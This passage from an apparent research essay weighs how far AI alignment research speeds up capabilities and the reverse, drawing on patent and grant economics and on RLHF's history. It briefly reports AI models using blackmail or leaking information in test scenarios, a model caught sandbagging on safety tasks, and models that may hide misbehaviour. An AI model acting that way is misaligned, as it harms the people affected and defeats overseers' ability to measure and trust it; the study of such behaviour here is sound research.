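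On tests of behaviour, more capable models have not reliably been safer. In fictional scenarios like those in "Agentic Misalignment", more capable models were more likely to use blackmail or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to take dangerous actions, found almost no correlation between capability and safety (about 0.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most inclined to take dangerous actions.

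Wang and colleagues also show that such figures are unreliable when few models are tested. With seven models, two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Company reports often compare only a handful of leading models, and this result is a good reason to ignore any correlation drawn from those comparisons.

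The studies disagree on which benchmarks measure capability. *PropensityBench* uses users' votes in LMArena to measure general capability, but Ren and colleagues treated the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment. They also listed GPQA under scalable oversight, while Wang and colleagues use it to measure knowledge. Given the high correlations in the 2024 study, the newer choices are more sensible.

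### Why correlated scores do not show a flow of ideas

A high correlation between safety and capability scores shows that models that do well on one kind of test also do well on the other. It is sometimes taken as proof that safety research benefits from capabilities research, but the correlation can arise without safety researchers learning anything. For example, if a larger model repeats fewer misconceptions because it was trained on more text, its developers have made progress on a safety benchmark without using any safety idea, old or new.

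Both scores may also depend on the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues estimated this for 21 of their models and found a 79.8% correlation with MT-Bench, slightly higher than the figure for capability. Using more computing power could therefore raise both scores even if the teams working on them never read each other's papers. The comparison also doesn't account for when advances in each field occurred, so it cannot show which field used the other's work.

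Likewise, a low correlation is poor evidence that the fields are separate, because ideas can pass between them without showing up in a ranking of models. Jailbreak resistance had little positive relationship with capability, yet researchers who train models to resist jailbreaks rely on reinforcement learning, adversarial training and other methods from elsewhere in machine learning.

Researchers could come closer to an answer by applying one safety method to models of several sizes from the same family and comparing each with an untreated copy. The method depends on capability if it helps only above a certain size, but not if it helps small models as much as large ones, even if the larger models score higher. Researchers would still need citations or interviews to find out where the method came from.

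Safety researchers can use high correlations to identify problems that shrink as models grow, and leave those to the rest of the industry. Ren and colleagues advise them to work on problems that will persist or get worse with scale.

### Models as research tools

Safety researchers also use capable models as tools to write code, generate test cases, grade answers and sort documents. Much of the 32.9% of work that scored 3 benefited from capability in this way, often because a stronger model was a better grader or source of data. Research can depend on capable models as tools even when it studies something else, and this dependence could grow quickly in subfields that have so far needed capable models least.

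Theory seems the area of safety research most likely to start needing more capable models. Its papers had the lowest scores in the dataset, but proofs are easy to check, and AI systems have become very good at mathematics. A post from May 2026 predicted that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027 and complained that almost nobody was building the tools to turn large amounts of computing power into mathematics useful for safety. If more people build those tools, theorists may come to depend on frontier models more than interpretability researchers do.

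#### Whether automation helps both fields equally

Capabilities researchers can use the same tools, so the balance between the fields depends on which one speeds up more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A capabilities researcher can see whether a model's score went up, but a safety researcher who sees fewer signs of misbehaviour has to work out whether the model has improved or has become better at hiding it.

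The same AI tool can speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose, as a made-up example, that engineering takes 80% of the time in capabilities research and 50% in safety research, and that AI makes engineering ten times faster and changes nothing else. A capabilities project that took 100 days now takes 28, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. A safety project of the same length now takes 55 days, or about 1.8 times as fast, so safety research falls further behind even though it has gained a great deal from the tool.

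One member of the safety community expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering than on new insight. The forecaster spent about a week on the model and calls it highly uncertain. A commenter on a similar forecast pointed out that capabilities researchers will face a feedback problem too. As models take on longer tasks, testing whether a change has helped takes longer, and outside pretraining researchers may lack a quick substitute for those tests. The gap could therefore be smaller than it seems from today's short tasks.

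Little evidence exists to settle this. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether gains in productivity differ between safety teams and other teams. They suggest several ways for companies to find out:

- testing AI systems separately on safety tasks and capabilities tasks;
- running controlled trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on both kinds of task;
- asking staff how much time AI saves them, and comparing the answers of safety teams with those of pretraining teams;
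- reporting the number of researchers in each team over time.

The staff survey is the easiest of these and could start at once, but people judge their own productivity badly. Trials are more reliable but much more expensive. Headcount is ambiguous, because a company might shrink a safety team that AI had made more productive or one that it no longer cared about. Most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover work such as interpretability or red-teaming.

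Evidence on research automation is mixed, and most of it does not separate capabilities research from alignment research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances into two, in scenarios where AI systems outperform people on month-long research projects. The report also notes that existing tests leave out real obstacles such as unclear goals and slow feedback.

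*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research on their own. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results. Today's agents will help safety research less if more of it is open-ended rather than made up of tasks with a checkable answer.

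Some safety tasks have checkable answers. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists examples such as finding a hidden flaw planted in a model, or making a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Researchers could delegate these tasks even to an AI system they do not fully trust, because they can measure the results. People would still have to choose which measures are worth improving and judge whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. In November 2026, safety research had a few narrow benchmarks and no large one, while capabilities research already had several benchmarks for AI systems that improve AI.

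A capable model may also do worse on safety research than it could. frmsaul cites OpenAI's report that it caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks. Measurements of how much AI helps each field would have to allow for this, since a low score on safety tasks could mean the tasks are hard or the model is holding back. Researchers are most likely to miss the difference on open-ended work, where they have no correct answer to compare with the model's.

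## Spillovers and what would have happened anyway

Citations, shared authors and lists of models can show that one field used another's work, but not what researchers would have done without it. Economists face the same problem when they try to measure how much companies gain from one another's research. They have developed several ways to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and researchers could adapt these to alignment and capabilities.

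A research spillover is a benefit to people who neither funded nor carried out the research. A firm that pays for research cannot keep all the resulting knowledge to itself, so other firms benefit without bearing the full cost (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*). The private return to the firm is therefore lower than the social return, which counts the gains to everyone.

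*Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (Kim and Magee, 2017) distinguishes economic spillovers between industries from the movement of knowledge between technologies. Either can occur without the other. If an engineer studies another company's patent, tries the idea and abandons it, knowledge has moved but nobody has gained. A laboratory gains from cheaper computer chips even if nobody there knows how the manufacturer cut the cost.

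A capabilities externality is a spillover from safety research to capabilities research. Economists usually measure spillovers in extra output and count them as a benefit. People who worry about the pace of AI may count the same spillover as a harm, so a large estimate would not settle whether the research was worth doing.

### Why a citation count is not an estimate

The size of a spillover is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. A citation matrix can't measure this by itself because it records only what happened.

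Suppose an alignment team publishes a method that also cuts the cost of training models by 10%. If companies spend $1 billion a year on such training, the method saves them $100 million a year. The spillover is about $1 billion if nobody else would have found the method for ten years, but only $50 million if a capabilities team was six months away from finding it. The paper could have the same number of citations in both cases.

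As in this example, a discovery would often have been made later anyway. Estimating the spillover therefore requires three quantities: how much the method helps each user, how widely people use it, and how much sooner they have it than they otherwise would have. Citations give a rough idea of how widely people use a method but almost no information about the other two.

The methods below come mainly from patent research and may work less well on academic papers. Kim and Magee cite evidence that patent citations are much less redundant than citations between papers, which suggests that patent citations track the flow of knowledge more closely.

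### Matched controls

In 1993, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson tested whether inventors learn more from people nearby. Inventors often cite local patents, but this is weak evidence of local learning because industries cluster geographically. Chip designers in Silicon Valley would cite many Silicon Valley patents even if distance made no difference to what they learned.

*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes how Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson tested for local spillovers in 1993. They started with 950 American patents from 1975 and 1,450 from 1980, which had received 4,750 and 5,200 citations respectively by the end of 1989. They matched each citing patent with a control patent in a similar technology that did not cite the original, then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as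 the original. The citing patents did so more often at the country, state and metropolitan levels, and the researchers took the excess as evidence of local spillovers.

*Revealing the spatial extent of patent citations in the UK* (Wilkinson and Arcaute, 2023) used the same design for British inventions. Of the patents that cited a British patent, 9.99% also came from Britain, compared with 5.63% of the controls. More than half of the apparent home advantage was therefore due to where inventors in each technology already worked. At the local level, the figures were 2.84% and 0.37%, a much larger proportional difference.

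#### The objection about broad categories

The result depends on how similar the controls are. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) argued in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers* that the technology classes used in the 1993 study were too broad. A control patent could share a class with the citing patent but belong to a different industry based elsewhere. When they used finer classes, the effects for states and metropolitan areas disappeared, but the effect for countries remained.

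The British data have the same weakness. Although Wilkinson and Arcaute matched controls by technology and year, 22.68% of the citing patents shared a narrower technology class with the original patent, compared with 14.25% of the controls. The citing patents were therefore closer to the original in subject as well as location. Wilkinson and Arcaute allowed for this in a further analysis and still found that local, regional and national boundaries mattered.

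Thompson and Fox-Kean used only patents from January 1976. Kwon and colleagues repeated the test on patents from all of 1976, which increased the number of original patents from 2,724 to 44,016, and again found no effect within the United States under the strictest matching. But they found significant effects at every level for patents from 1986, 1996 and 2006, and these effects grew over time. The objection was sound for the 1976 patents, but it does not show that local spillovers are absent in general.

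Another way around the problem is to compare citations within a single patent. Patent examiners add references that the inventor left out, and the inventor may never have seen those patents. In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Thompson (2006) compared these references with the inventor's own. The inventors' references were 20% more likely than the examiners' to come from the same country as the citing patent. American inventors' references were 25% more likely to come from the same state or metropolitan area. Because both kinds of reference belong to the same patent, the analyst does not have to find a similar patent for comparison.

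#### The same test for AI papers

Matched controls could show whether capabilities researchers learn more from alignment colleagues at their own company than from alignment researchers elsewhere. For each capabilities paper that cites an alignment paper, an analyst would find another capabilities paper on the same topic, from the same month, that does not cite it. If the citing papers came from the same company as the alignment paper more often than the controls did, that would suggest working in the same company helps knowledge spread.

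Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection would apply here too. A category such as reinforcement learning covers both chatbots and robots that learn to walk, and a paper on chatbots is much more likely to draw on alignment research. But matching too narrowly can hide a real spillover, because two papers on nearly the same method may both depend on the alignment paper, one directly and the other through a colleague or a later paper.

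Peer review offers a rough equivalent of the examiner's references. An analyst could compare the references in a paper's first public version with those its authors added after review. Reviewers request some of the added references, and the authors may not have used that work. The comparison would be less clean than Thompson's, because authors also add references to work they had forgotten or that has appeared since. It would also require access to every version of each paper.

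Even with good controls, this method shows only who learns from whom, not how much later the citing researchers would have found the idea themselves.

### Weighted pools of research spending

Researchers can also look for spillovers without tracking individual citations, by testing whether a firm does better when other firms in similar technologies spend more on research. But these firms may also be its competitors. Their research can give the firm useful knowledge, but it can also produce better products that take away its customers. If the two effects cancel out, a simple comparison will suggest that there are no spillovers.

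Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* by measuring how close firms are in technology and, separately, how close they are in the markets they serve. In the version of the method that Lucking and colleagues used, the closeness of firms i and j in technology is:

closeness = Σ(TᵢₖTⱼₖ) ÷ √(ΣTᵢₖ² × ΣTⱼₖ²)

Here Tᵢₖ is the share of firm i's patents in technology class k, and the sums run over 426 classes. Closeness is 1 for firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for firms with no classes in common. For example, if one firm's patents are split evenly between batteries and motors, and another's are split evenly between batteries and glass, their closeness is 0.5.

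The researchers calculate the pool of knowledge available to a firm by multiplying every other firm's stock of past research spending by its closeness to that firm and adding up the results. A firm with a closeness of 0.5 and a research stock of $200 million adds $100 million to the pool. A second pool, which measures research by competitors, uses the same formula but bases closeness on shares of sales across industries instead of shares of patents.

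The method works only if closeness in technology differs from closeness in product markets. In an earlier draft with the same title, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010) give the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel, which were all close in technology. But only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors. They also set out how research by technological neighbours and by product-market rivals should affect a firm.

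| Outcome for the firm | More research by firms with similar technology | More research by competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rise | No direct effect |
| Productivity | Rises | No direct effect |
| Market value | Rises | Falls |
| The firm's own research spending | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |

#### Ruling out a common cause

A positive relationship between a firm's productivity and its technology pool might not be evidence of a spillover. A scientific breakthrough could lead every firm in an area to spend more on research and make them all more productive, even if none learned from the others.

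Bloom and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in American tax rules. When a state increases its tax credit for research, firms with laboratories there have a reason to spend more on research even if no new scientific opportunities have appeared. They could then test whether other firms with similar technology also did better. This works if the tax change affects those firms only through the extra research.

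The 2010 draft used data for 1981–2001 and estimated a social return of 38% and a private return of 20%, measured by the output gained from a small increase in research. In the published article, Bloom and colleagues put the social return at at least twice the private return. Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and the sample to 1,985 firms, and estimated a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%, a ratio of about four to one. The ratio evidently depends on the sample and the model, but in all three versions the knowledge gains were larger than the losses to competitors.

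Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms produced smaller social returns because they tended to work in technological niches, where few others could use their results. The same may be true of alignment research. Few capabilities researchers work on problems related to the theory of rational agents, so a small group studying that theory probably helps them less than a similarly funded group working on methods for training chatbots.

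#### Obstacles in AI

Applying this method to AI would require knowing how much each organisation spends on alignment and on capabilities, which companies rarely publish. Counts of papers or staff could stand in for spending, but they would leave out unpublished research and treat a large training run the same as a short theoretical paper.

There are also too few frontier companies. Lucking and colleagues studied nearly two thousand firms across a wide range of technologies and markets, and the correlation between their two pools was only 0.43. Frontier AI companies use similar methods and sell similar products, so the two pools would probably rise and fall together. Using several hundred research groups from universities, companies and non-profits as the units would give a larger sample. For such groups, losing staff or being beaten to a result might be the equivalent of losing customers.

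The closeness formula gives the same value in both directions, so by itself it cannot show which field draws more on the other. An analyst would have to test separately whether more alignment research raises nearby groups' capabilities output and whether more capabilities research raises their alignment output.

### Accidental differences in funding

Tax changes and the rules of grant-making bodies both make research vary for reasons that have little to do with scientific opportunity. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States.

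If areas with more public money produce more patents, the money may have caused them, or the NIH may have chosen areas that were already promising. To tell these apart, Azoulay and colleagues needed differences in funding that did not reflect promise. Each NIH committee ranks the applications it reviews against each other, so an application's chances depend partly on how good the others are. Two areas with equally good applications can therefore receive different amounts of money.

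The researchers then linked the grants to later patents by private companies and compared areas that had been lucky with areas that had not. Comparing only successful and unsuccessful applicants would have missed most of what companies did with the results, because a spillover by definition reaches people other than the grant holder. Comparing areas also accounts for any private research that the public money displaced, so the estimate is a net effect.

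An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents, according to the working paper's abstract. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of the same paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 3.1. These figures imply between $3 million and $4.5 million of funding per patent. Both come from the same research team and method and concern the same funder, so the gap between them suggests that neither is precise.

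Of the economists' methods, this method is the best suited to a question about alignment funding because it estimates the effect of additional money. But it requires a very large funder with fixed rules and decades of records, as well as an outcome that researchers can count. Patents serve that purpose in medicine, but AI researchers often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

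### Clean and dirty technologies

Economists have also compared a protective technology with the one it is meant to offset. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Ralf Martin and Myra Mohnen compared the knowledge spillovers from patents for clean and dirty technologies, the nearest precedent for comparing alignment and capabilities. In *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies*, Hötte, Pichler and Lafond (2020) write that a growing number of patent studies have found green inventions to be more novel than other inventions, with a more pervasive effect on later innovation.

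High citation counts for clean patents suggest that protective technologies can contribute to other research, but they don't show who benefits. A heavily cited clean patent may have helped other clean inventors or the makers of coal plants, with opposite effects on emissions. For alignment research, the total spillover matters less than the part that reaches capabilities research.

The comparison also has a weakness that better data would not fix. Solar panels can replace coal plants, so progress in solar power can shrink the dirty industry. Developers apply alignment research to capable models rather than replacing the models with it, and it may make those models easier to sell. It is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney, since a better filter can keep the plant in business. Patents for pollution control would therefore be a better comparison than patents for clean energy as a whole.

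Clean technologies also differ greatly from one another. According to Hötte and colleagues, 35% to 65% of the citations in recent patents for solar cells, biofuels and nuclear fusion were to scientific papers, while the share for wind, hydroelectric power and nuclear fission was below 10%. An average across clean technologies describes neither group well, and an average for alignment would hide similar differences between its subfields.

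Patent examiners attach a standard tag to inventions that reduce emissions, so everyone who studies energy patents can start from the same labels, which do not depend on the inventor's motives or on the analyst. This is a clear advantage over studies of alignment, each of which has to make its own labels. The tags are not perfect, however. Hötte and colleagues found milk churns among the hydroelectric patents, probably because both use rotating paddles.

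### A design for alignment and capabilities

A study of whether alignment research speeds up capabilities could follow the NIH example. The treatment would be an increase in alignment research for reasons unrelated to its usefulness for capabilities, such as an extra grant. The comparison group would be similar topics, teams or papers that missed out for equally accidental reasons. The outcome would be later progress in capabilities.

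The outcome is the hardest of these to choose. Citations from capabilities papers are easy to count but have the faults already described. Adoption would be a better measure, counted by how many published training programs use a method or how many technical reports on new models mention it. The best measure would combine adoption with tests of how the method changes a model's general capability. These tests are expensive, so an analyst would probably run them only for the most widely used methods.

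#### Grant cut-offs

If a funder supports applications that score above a cutoff, the projects just above and just below it should be nearly equal in quality, so any later difference between them likely comes from the funding. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

There are probably too few alignment grants to measure the effect of funding by comparing projects just above and just below a funder's cut-off. Suppose, as an invented example, that funded projects receive an average of 15 citations from capabilities papers within three years, with a standard deviation of 30, and that funding accounts for five of the 15. A study would need about 565 projects on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. A funder that receives 20 applications near its cut-off each year would need more than 50 years to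 collect that many.

Several funders could pool their records to collect enough applications near the funding cutoff sooner, and a measure less skewed than raw citations would reduce the number needed. Funders could also hold a lottery among these applications, so that staff could not push their favourites over the cutoff. The comparison would still understate the effect of funding, because good applicants who are rejected often find money elsewhere. If half of the rejected applicants did so, it would show only about half of the effect.

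A funder could also ask all applicants near the funding cutoff what they did in the following two years. Their answers would show directly how much alignment research would have happened without the grants.

#### Team closures and lost funding

The sudden loss of a research team is another source of evidence. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. An analyst could check whether progress then slowed in the capabilities topics closest to that team's work, compared with similar topics that weren't close to it.

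But members of a closed team can take their knowledge elsewhere. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, joined Anthropic the same month and continued working on alignment. Because the closure moved some of the research to another company, finding no slowdown in capabilities progress would not prove that the research had been useless to it. Companies may also close the teams whose work they value least.

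Losing a funder is less likely to depend on the value of the research. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, could no longer honour many of its grants, including some for AI safety, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed what both fields worked on and brought in new researchers and money. Comparing the years before and after would therefore mix the effects of the two events. Comparing projects that lost their grants with similar projects that had other funders would be much better, since ChatGPT affected both groups.

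#### Delayed publication

A change in American law shows what researchers can learn from the timing of publication. From November 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) studied one million patents filed in the three years before and the three years after the change.

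After the change, patents received their first few citations 12% to 20% sooner, measured from the date of application. They received 4% to 19% more citations in the ten years after disclosure. Very similar patents overlapped less than before, while distant but related patents overlapped more. Earlier publication plausibly helped inventors avoid duplicating one another and draw on more distant work. However, the law applied across the patent system, so anyone using it as an experiment has to rule out the effects of other changes around 2000, such as the end of the dot-com boom.

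An AI company could run a cleaner version of this experiment by choosing at random which finished alignment papers to publish at once and which to hold for six months. The useful figure would be how much later capabilities researchers adopted the delayed methods:

pass-through = delay in adoption ÷ delay in publication

If a six-month delay in publication postponed adoption by two months, the pass-through would be one third. A pass-through of 1 would mean that capabilities researchers depended entirely on the published paper. A value near 0 could mean that they would have found the method anyway, or had heard about it through talks and friends. This design comes closest to measuring how much sooner capabilities researchers get a method.

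The experiment would also make other alignment researchers wait for the same papers. It would measure the effect of publishing existing research, but it would not show what would have happened if the company had never done that research, because its own capabilities staff could still use the results.

#### The opposite direction

A study of how much alignment research gains from capabilities research would use access to a better model as the treatment. The release of a strong model with public weights is one opportunity. Interpretability researchers can use the weights immediately, while most theorists have little use for them. If interpretability output then rises further above its pre-release trend than theory output does, the difference is an estimate of the model's effect.

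That estimate would be reliable only if the two subfields would otherwise have kept growing at the same relative rates, and they might not have. Popular models attract students and money, and newcomers may prefer interpretability for reasons unrelated to the weights. It would be better to compare applicants who received access to the same model or computing cluster with those who did not, if the organisation had more good applicants than places.

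Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. The company could treat this wait as a small experiment and compare what its alignment and capabilities researchers achieve during it. Two weeks is too short to affect published papers, but internal records of experiments might show a difference.

### Assumptions that would probably fail

All these designs need a comparison group that the treatment does not reach. Alignment and capabilities researchers read the same preprints, attend the same conferences and sometimes share an office, so a useful idea from a funded project will soon reach the unfunded ones. This shrinks the difference between the groups, so the estimated spillover is too small. Comparing whole topics, as Azoulay and colleagues did, reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

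The designs also assume that existing trends would have continued. Alignment research has grown so quickly from such a small base that its past trend is a poor guide to what would have happened anyway. Kim and Magee found that knowledge flows between 29 technologies tended to increase mostly where links already existed. Capabilities papers may therefore cite alignment research more each year even if no particular grant or paper caused the increase. Comparison topics should have had similar links with alignment research before the treatment.

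Grants, like fellowships, can also affect capabilities by changing which field people work in. An analyst estimating the total effect of funding should include this, but would have to separate it out to estimate the effect of the research itself, which isn't possible from the grant alone.

Unpublished work could bias the results in either direction. If a company uses an alignment method in secret, the measured spillover will be too low. But if it stops publishing its capabilities research just as an alignment team closes, progress will seem to slow because the team closed, and the measured spillover will be too high.

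The average effect of ordinary grants may matter less than the effect of a few exceptional ideas. A study based on a grant cut-off compares projects that barely won funding with projects that barely missed it, and an idea that changes how the industry trains its models is unlikely to be among them. If such ideas account for most of the spillover, the study could correctly find a small effect for the typical grant and still miss most of what alignment research has done for capabilities. To estimate the effect of these ideas, researchers would have to work out, for each method, who else was close to finding it and what developers would have used instead.

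## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a disputed case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment idea to have changed how the industry trains its models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it to get AI systems to do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In early 2023 one of its inventors and several critics disagreed about how much it had sped up AI, partly because they were estimating different things.

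### How the method works

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries is better. RLHF turns such judgements into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three RLHF steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

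They started with imitation. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to answer in the same way. This is called supervised training. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices:

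probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it gives 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

In the last step, which involved no people, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had not learned from only about 70% of the time, and a language model trained too hard to raise its scores would learn to exploit its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model's answers drifted away from those of the supervised version.

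### From video games to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, first used the method at scale on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. Feedback on less than 1% of what the system did was enough for it to learn most of the tasks. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in a formula.

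Paul Christiano wanted to move on to language quickly, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. His colleagues at OpenAI finished a first language project in 2019, and after progress on a later project on summarising text, he thought the method was ready for products. InstructGPT followed, and contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

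When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it said it had used the same training method as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. ChatGPT also started from a newer model, which had finished its initial training early that year.

Later methods have simplified or extended RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three that adjust the language model without necessarily learning a reward function. One, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Another needs only a label marking a single answer as desirable or not. Constitutional AI has a model make many of the comparisons. Developers of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics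 and code, where a program can supply the reward. Most conversation has no checkable answer, so developers still need judgements from people or models.

### What RLHF took from capabilities research

The formula for comparisons comes from 1952 work in statistics. Other researchers had already trained systems on human preferences, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as scaling the idea up to modern deep learning, and to do that they relied heavily on capabilities research. They used two recent reinforcement learning algorithms, published in 2015 and 2016, and kept almost all the settings that worked on ordinary tasks. The games and robot simulator they used were also standard tools in that research.

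InstructGPT used a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to train an existing language model, GPT-3, further. For the 175-billion-parameter version, the reinforcement learning used for alignment took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

The failed prototype of 2017 suggests RLHF for language depended on better language models, though not the largest ones. The small InstructGPT had fewer parameters than the biggest GPT-2 model of 2019, although its reward model had 6 billion. More ambitious alignment methods that build on RLHF seem to have needed better models still. Christiano says most of this follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and started to succeed with later models. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something else.

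### The 2023 exchange

In an essay in early 2023, Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF. He argued that safety research in general adds little to capabilities, and that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' revenue. In his view, imitation worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

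Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

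Christiano called the figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including what companies such as Google spent internally. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he would probably agree with an increase of that size. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra investment went more directly towards building such systems than most AI investment does, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

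The estimate of one to four weeks covers the release of ChatGPT, not the invention of RLHF. Christiano believed that a chatbot trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so he would attribute only a small part of those weeks to RLHF. He separately guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. None of these figures comes from a worked-out model, and both men presented them as rough guesses.

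Their disagreement covers three quantities, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Quantity | Habryka | Christiano | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical gain over the next best method | Large enough to decide whether a product is viable | Modest | Models trained both ways from the same starting point |
| How much sooner the method arrived | Considerably, since few others were working on it | Little, since others would have built it once it mattered | Dates of independent work by other groups |
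| Investment attracted | About $10 billion, mostly owed to RLHF | Perhaps $10 billion for ChatGPT, little of it owed to RLHF | Investment data, plus a way to separate RLHF from the rest of the product |

Citations measure none of these directly, though they can help to identify groups that reached the method independently.

### The technical gain

The most direct comparison comes from Ouyang and colleagues. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time over plain GPT-3, and 73.4% of the time over a model of the same size that had only the supervised training. On the scale of the reward formula, these are leads of about 1.7 and 1.0. By that measure, roughly 60% of the improvement over GPT-3 came from the ranking and reinforcement steps, and 40% from the supervised training.

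This favours Habryka, but the split is rough. InstructGPT beat a carefully prompted GPT-3 only 71% of the time. A good prompt therefore achieved about as much as imitation did, which fits Christiano's remark about cruder fixes. The full method also used tens of thousands of extra prompts with human rankings, so the comparison does not show how well imitation would have done if OpenAI had spent the same money on more and better examples.

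*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more computing power OpenAI would have needed in the initial training to get the same improvement without InstructGPT's methods. It would have needed more than 3,900 times as much for following instructions and more than 130 times as much for some other language tests. On many tests, the methods produced no gain. The first figure is so large partly because ordinary training on web text is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions. All the figures cover imitation and reinforcement learning together, so they do not help to choose between Habryka's and Christiano's views.

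Tests of knowledge and understanding show little or no gain:

- Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained by imitation, with its successor text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. The newer model was about as good on most language-understanding tasks and worse on a few, such as judging whether a film review is positive.
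- OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Individual results moved in both directions. The score on the quantitative part of a graduate admissions test rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on a school mathematics test fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.
- In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), the version of GPT-4 without this training did 3% to 5% better on medical questions than the released one.

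The first of these comparisons tests only what reinforcement learning added, because both models learned from human feedback. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model-written answers that people had given the top score. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

RLHF evidently made people much more willing to use a model while adding little to what it knows. Exam scores don't measure this change, but it still counts as a capabilities gain because a small model that people prefer to one over a hundred times its size is much cheaper to run.

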